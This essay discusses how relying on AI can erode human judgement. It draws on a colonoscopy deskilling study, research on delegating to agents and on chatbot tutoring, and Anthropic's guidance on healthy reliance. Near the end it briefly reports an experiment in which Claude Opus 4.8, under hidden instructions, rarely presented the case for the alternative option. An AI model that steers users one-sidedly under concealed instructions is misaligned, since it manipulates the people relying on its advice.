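In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can help by pointing out possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who were used to this help had become worse at finding adenomas without it.

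The Decoder reports that researchers studied 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

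This observational study compared one period with another, so something besides the AI could have caused the drop. The later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors might have been busier. After the AI arrived, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 0.73 times what they had been before, and 0.69 times when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, so age and sex don't explain the drop. In The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk say they saw it in several centres and among most of the doctors. A problem at one hospital is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a change that affected all of them could still explain the drop.

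It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they may have remembered what an adenoma looks like but searched less carefully without the AI's prompts. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspects that over-reliance was partly to blame. If the problem is attention, doctors might recover quickly after a reminder. But trainees who have always had the AI might never acquire the skill.

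The study doesn't show that the centres were wrong to introduce the AI. As The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* notes, many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while using it. Suppose the AI raises detection by eight percentage points when it is on, and getting used to it lowers detection by six points when it is off. A hospital that uses it in more than about 43% of colonoscopies would find more adenomas overall.

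A later study of a different kind of work also found a drawback to delegating. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. The study was small and covered only one task, so it is more direct evidence of a failure to check than of any lasting loss of ability.

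### Practising without the AI

The man could try to keep his judgement by working out one question in ten before he asks the AI, then following the AI's answer as usual. This would take some extra time, but his decisions would be as good as before. He might become attached to his own answer, however, and answering first didn't help the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial. He will do best to keep this practice separate from the decision.

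In some jobs, people can't practise on real cases without putting someone at risk. If a doctor switches the AI off during a colonoscopy, she may miss an adenoma that it would have found. She could instead practise on recordings of old examinations, or search each section of the bowel herself before switching the AI on to check it. The Decoder reports that experts recommend that doctors regularly practise without AI, but the colonoscopy study didn't test whether this works.

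The man should also check at least some of his practice answers against something other than the AI, such as a pharmacist's opinion or what later happened to patients. If he compares them only with the AI's answers, he will learn to give its answers, including the wrong ones. He could become right 90% of the time and still be no use as a check on the AI, because when he disagreed with it, he would mostly be wrong. His answers would be like his sister's imperfect memory of the AI's answers, which carried no information beyond those answers.

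How the AI helps may also matter. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did better in the practice sessions than students who practised without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam where no one could use AI. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. This somewhat supports Jäger's Socratic approach, although learning school mathematics isn't the same as keeping a professional skill.

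Individuals have little reason to practise their own judgement on their own initiative. If an AI is wrong once in a thousand times, a doctor might practise judging cases herself for years without catching a mistake she would otherwise have missed. The main benefit is that many capable people could together notice if the AI went wrong, and each of them gets that benefit whether or not they practise. A hospital can solve this by setting aside practice time for everyone. Smith similarly concludes that preserving judgement is a problem of institutional design, and warns that its benefits will become harder to measure as machines improve.

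### One developer's answer

Developers can also affect how much people come to depend on AI. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company wants the models to have. They don't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest, but they accept reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve.

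Anthropic doesn't object to people believing things they can't easily verify. It compares relying on an AI with relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust depends on its reliability. That fits both the preemption view and the total evidence view. But Anthropic also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking, because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

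The analysts' experiment shows how easily an agent can fall short of this. KIberblick reports that the experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 and that, under hidden instructions, the model rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The researchers wrote those instructions on purpose, but people who build products on a model can write hidden instructions too. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

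Smith's argument is also a problem for their test of acceptable reliance. A doctor might endorse each of 10,000 requests on reflection and still regret their combined effect on her judgement. She would have to reflect on the whole pattern, and an AI with access to only one conversation can't do that for her. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) looks for wider patterns in 1.5 million conversations and reports that the potential for AI to undermine people's judgement appears to be increasing. But a person's skill can decline over years without any single conversation looking harmful. If the man wants to get better at judging medicines, he should tell the AI so and ask it for a hint before the answer.
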